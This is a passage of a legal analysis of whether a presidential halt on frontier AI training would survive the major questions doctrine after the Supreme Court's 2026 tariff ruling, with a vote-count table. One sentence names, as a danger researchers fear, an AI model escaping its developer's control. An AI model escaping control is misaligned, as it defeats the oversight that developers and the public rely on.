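The government's second proposed exception was for foreign affairs, where it wanted courts to read unclear statutes in the president's favor. Roberts accepted that the president has some constitutional powers of his own in this field and that Congress may want to give him flexibility. But the government had conceded that the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. Roberts saw no reason to expect Congress to give that power away in vague language, "whatever may be said of other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

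He thought both exceptions rested on the idea that courts should read a statute broadly because it deals with the gravest problems. He answered that "[t]here is no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine," since a law can address a major problem without granting every major power that might help solve it.

His answer on emergencies applies easily to AI. Arnold & Porter expects challengers to use it whenever an agency cites a crisis in public health, national security or financial stability. His answer on foreign affairs depends more on the particular power involved, but it still helps those challenging a halt to AI training, because the Constitution also gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce.

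War might make some difference, since the government did not defend the tariffs as an exercise of war powers. But the 1952 case that Roberts quoted was also about a wartime action. During the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorized the seizure. So even in wartime, a president could not assume that the Constitution alone lets him take control of a domestic industry.

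### How the justices divided

Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have upheld the tariffs. He agreed that they were major but thought IEEPA clearly authorized them. Separately, he argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs at all. He thought the doctrine's two justifications, protecting Congress's lawmaking power and reflecting what Congress usually intends, were weak there because the Court has long let Congress delegate more freely in foreign affairs and Congress often chooses broad words on purpose.

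Kavanaugh relied partly on *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the hostage settlement, while admitting that no statute specifically authorized the suspension. He also cited *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which concerned the detention of an American citizen who had fought alongside the Taliban. The main opinion held that Congress had permitted the detention by authorizing force after the September 11 attacks, although the law never mentioned detention. Both measures affected Americans inside the United States, so an order can have large domestic effects and still qualify for Kavanaugh's exception.

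Justice Gorsuch would ask whether the president has constitutional power to issue the order even if the statute does not authorize it. Gorsuch wrote that the doctrine does not apply when the president uses only his own constitutional powers, and that it may apply with less force when his powers overlap with those of Congress, as they do over the armed forces. He explained *Hamdi* and *Dames & Moore* as cases of overlap.

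Gorsuch thought Kavanaugh's exception had no clear limit. Climate change and COVID-19 were global problems, yet the Court had applied the doctrine to measures against both. Kavanaugh replied that judges have no settled way to identify the president's "inherent" or "independent" powers, so Gorsuch's test would produce chaos. Each identified a real weakness in the other's test, and both weaknesses matter for AI because it is a commercial technology that governments also treat as strategic.

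Justice Barrett joined Roberts in rejecting both exceptions, but she does not think Congress must always spell out a major power. Her example is a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. An overnight trip to an amusement park would probably exceed those instructions, even though the children would enjoy it. Gorsuch answered that the example works only because the babysitter is using borrowed authority. *What Makes a Question Major* (2026) likewise connects the example to the expectation that Congress will speak clearly when handing over decisions of vast significance.

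This disagreement could matter in an emergency. If a child broke an arm, most people would expect the babysitter to pay for treatment without asking first. On Barrett's approach, a real emergency could also be part of the context that makes a broader reading natural. Gorsuch's historical examples suggest a stricter rule. He cited an 1841 English case in which a mine's manager borrowed on the owners' credit to deal with a sudden emergency. The court held that the manager lacked that power because the owners had not expressly given it to him.

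Justice Kagan wrote for the three justices who decided the case without the doctrine. She counted nine verbs in the relevant part of IEEPA, such as "regulate" and "prohibit", and 11 types of transaction, such as "importation" and "use", which combine into 99 powers. The tariffs rested on one of these, the power to "regulate importation". She concluded that it does not cover tariffs because none of the other 98 lets the President raise revenue.

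Her method would be more favorable to a halt in one respect, because prohibiting the use of property is among the 99 powers. But all of those powers require a foreign interest in the property. Officials might argue that a developer's foreign shareholders supply that interest. That theory would bring most large American companies under IEEPA, making the asserted power enormous. Jackson would also consult the congressional reports on the law, which describe a power to control or freeze transactions in foreign-owned property.

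### Whether a training halt is a foreign-affairs measure

An order to stop a US company's training run on US soil regulates domestic commerce. When Kavanaugh explained why the tariffs were a foreign-affairs measure, he noted that they did not apply to goods produced in America. A training halt would apply to products made in America.

Thomas might object even more strongly. In his own dissent, he argued that Congress can freely give the president power over foreign trade, because importing is a privilege. But he treated rules for trade among the states as part of a core lawmaking power that Congress cannot delegate, even explicitly. If he saw a halt as such a rule, he might reject it even if Congress had clearly authorized it.

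The government would therefore need a foreign element, most obviously rivalry with China. That rationale fits poorly with a halt by the United States alone, which would slow American developers and leave Chinese ones free to continue. A halt would make more sense as part of an agreement in which both countries pause. Kavanaugh emphasized that presidents use tariffs as bargaining chips, and a president could describe a halt the same way.

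An international agreement would also help the government with Justice Gorsuch, because the president has constitutional power to negotiate with other countries. *Dames & Moore* would be the government's best precedent, but the settlement in that case disposed of claims against a foreign government, while an AI agreement would determine what American companies may build at home. The law professor Kristen Eichensehr examines how the tariff opinions might affect international agreements and claims settlements. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Eichensehr on the Major Questions Doctrine, Exceptions, and Foreign Affairs* (2026), she concludes that the competing exceptions leave it unclear whether, and how, the Court will apply the doctrine in such cases.

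Theft is a more direct foreign threat. If spies could copy a model's weights, finishing the training run might give a rival government the model. But the usual remedy would be better security, and a general halt would also stop developers who are already well protected.

An order would come closest to the president's own powers if it concerned military use. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) applies Gorsuch's test to the Biden administration's 2022 limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He reasons that the president has no constitutional power to stop a private company from selling civilian technology abroad, so those controls depend entirely on the Export Control Reform Act. For chips that go into weapons or military communications, the president can also point to his role as commander in chief.

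Frontier models, like AI chips, have both civilian and military uses. The chips' value to adversaries' militaries is one concern behind US export policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). By Del Terzo's reasoning, a model built mainly for programmers and office workers would be near the civilian end. A halt is also harder to defend than an export ban, because nothing leaves the country. Challengers could question the urgency of a threat from China by citing President Trump's December 2025 announcement that Nvidia could sell its second-best AI chip there.

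Del Terzo considers reviews of foreign investment easier to defend. The Defense Production Act lets the president block a foreign takeover of an American company if there is credible evidence of a threat to national security, and courts cannot review his findings. The president could use this power to keep a foreign buyer from acquiring an AI developer, but not to stop the developer's training.

A security purpose also cannot override a limit that Congress wrote into the statute. Courts blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA because the statute exempts informational materials. Congress then passed a law in 2024 aimed at apps controlled by foreign adversaries, and the Supreme Court later upheld it.

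The three example orders differ in how well they fit a foreign-affairs exception:

- **General halt:** this has the weakest claim, unless it carries out an international agreement. It covers every developer regardless of foreign ties. If competition with China were enough to make it a foreign-affairs measure, an order restricting steelmaking or university research might qualify too.
- **Threshold halt:** a 90-day pause could give diplomats time to negotiate or developers time to improve security. But the threshold measures computation, which says little about whether a particular run is exposed to foreign spies.
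- **Single-company halt:** this has the strongest claim if officials have specific evidence, such as a foreign intelligence service inside the developer's network. Like the June 2026 export-control letter, it would address one company.

Some of the dangers that most worry AI researchers have no foreign element. One is that a model in an American data center will escape its developer's control. An order based on that danger alone would not meet IEEPA's requirement that the threat come at least in substantial part from abroad. The danger, however serious, also would not make the halt a foreign-affairs measure.

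### Evidence of danger and the size of the question

Evidence of grave danger strengthens the case for a halt, but it also makes the question look more significant, as the tariffs' projected benefits did in *Learning Resources*.

Suppose officials say that a 90-day threshold halt would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected benefit is:

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

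That is about twice the nearly $50 billion at stake in the eviction case, even if the halt costs developers nothing. Claiming a reduction of only a tenth of a point would lower the benefit to $10 billion but also make the order seem less necessary.

The government could respond that a power can be narrow even when the danger it addresses is large. The power to close one burning building is narrow, even if the fire threatens a whole city. Roberts wrote about the significance of the authority the president had asserted, which supports this distinction. The trillions he cited came from a sweeping power, used to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner. Halting training at a single company would use a narrow power, though the benefits could be just as large because the danger is so great.

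No court has decided whether benefits of that kind make a question major, but the distinction deserves some weight. Without it, officials would have more trouble using a modest power to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent a nuisance. The distinction would do little to support the general halt, because the power to stop a whole industry's largest training runs is itself enormous.

Evidence of danger could still help the government even if it makes the question major. When challengers ask a judge to suspend an order while the case continues, the judge normally considers the public interest. Convincing evidence of a catastrophic risk might persuade the judge to leave the order in force. That decision could matter more than the final ruling for a 90-day order, which could expire before the case ends.

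### Emergency laws and unforeseen dangers

A deeper objection is that Congress writes emergency laws because it cannot predict every danger. Kavanaugh made this point about IEEPA, which Congress passed in 1977 while it was cutting back presidential power after Watergate and the Vietnam War. He argued that Congress still kept broad emergency powers so that presidents could deal with threats that are hard or impossible to foresee. Nobody in 1977 could have listed frontier AI among those threats. If courts require an emergency law to name the specific danger, presidents won't be able to use it against the unforeseen dangers it was written for.

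Kavanaugh added that the president's power under IEEPA has limits. The statute requires a foreign threat, emergencies end after a year unless renewed, and the president must report to Congress.

The plurality trusted these limits less because of how long presidents have kept emergencies in effect. Gorsuch worried about how later presidents would use the same power. The government had acknowledged that another president could declare a climate emergency and impose tariffs on gasoline-powered cars. Judges could similarly ask whether a president who may halt AI training in an emergency may also halt oil drilling.

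Kavanaugh's argument is strong for new dangers but weaker for new powers. IEEPA lists the actions a president may take and the property they may affect. He can use those actions against a threat nobody imagined in 1977, but that does not mean he may take other actions or apply the listed ones to other property.

Congress also would not have needed to predict frontier AI to authorize a halt. Gorsuch denied that the doctrine requires particular words, and said that the phrase "monetary exactions on foreign imports" would have covered tariffs just as well as the word "tariff" would. A law that let the president suspend dangerous industrial research during an emergency could likewise cover AI training without mentioning computers. But none of the three statutes a president might use grants such a power.

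### The likely votes

The table gives estimates of which justices would apply the doctrine if a halt were otherwise a major question. The count is based on the nine justices who decided *Learning Resources* in February 2026 and could change if the Court's membership does.

| Justices | Position in *Learning Resources* | Halt the Court sees as domestic | Halt with a strong foreign element |
|---|---|---|---|
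| Roberts | Rejected both exceptions for tariffs | Apply | Probably apply |
| Gorsuch | Doctrine may be weaker where the president has power of his own | Apply | Apply, perhaps with less force |
| Barrett | Doctrine is part of reading a statute in context | Apply in her form | Probably apply in her form |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito | Doctrine does not apply in foreign affairs | Probably apply | Probably not apply |
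| Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson | Used ordinary interpretation | Not apply | Not apply |
| **Votes to apply the doctrine** | **Three** | **Six** | **Three** |

The count for a domestic halt is fairly reliable because all six justices in that column have applied the doctrine to domestic policies. Crowell & Moring's *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026) also concludes that a majority of the Court is still willing to use the doctrine, though not in every case about executive action. If Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it to a halt, challengers would still need two of the three dissenters.

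Those dissenters' votes would be harder to predict if the president cited China or national security in support of a largely domestic order. Kavanaugh sometimes described his exception as covering foreign-affairs statutes, which would favor an order under IEEPA. Elsewhere he wrote of "national security or foreign policy contexts", which might include the Defense Production Act. But all three dissenters voted against the power-plant rule and the workplace vaccination mandate, though both addressed global problems. Thomas is also unlikely to treat domestic training as foreign affairs, given his view of trade among the states. On balance, the doctrine would probably apply to a general halt that rested only on rivalry with China.

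Del Terzo finds Barrett's approach harder to predict than Gorsuch's because it depends on a statute's text, history and surrounding practice together. If her contextual reading does not count as applying the doctrine, there are five votes instead of six for applying it to a domestic halt, and losing any one of the dissenters would leave no majority.

The count for a halt with a strong foreign element matches Kavanaugh's reading of the decision, which was that six justices would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs, three because they reject it and three because they favor the exception. Lower courts have little to guide them. When no opinion has a majority, they usually follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result, and Kavanaugh doubted that this rule would make the plurality's discussion of the doctrine binding.

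The exception alone would not be enough for the government to win. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson could still reject a halt on an ordinary reading of IEEPA if officials failed to show a foreign interest in the property.
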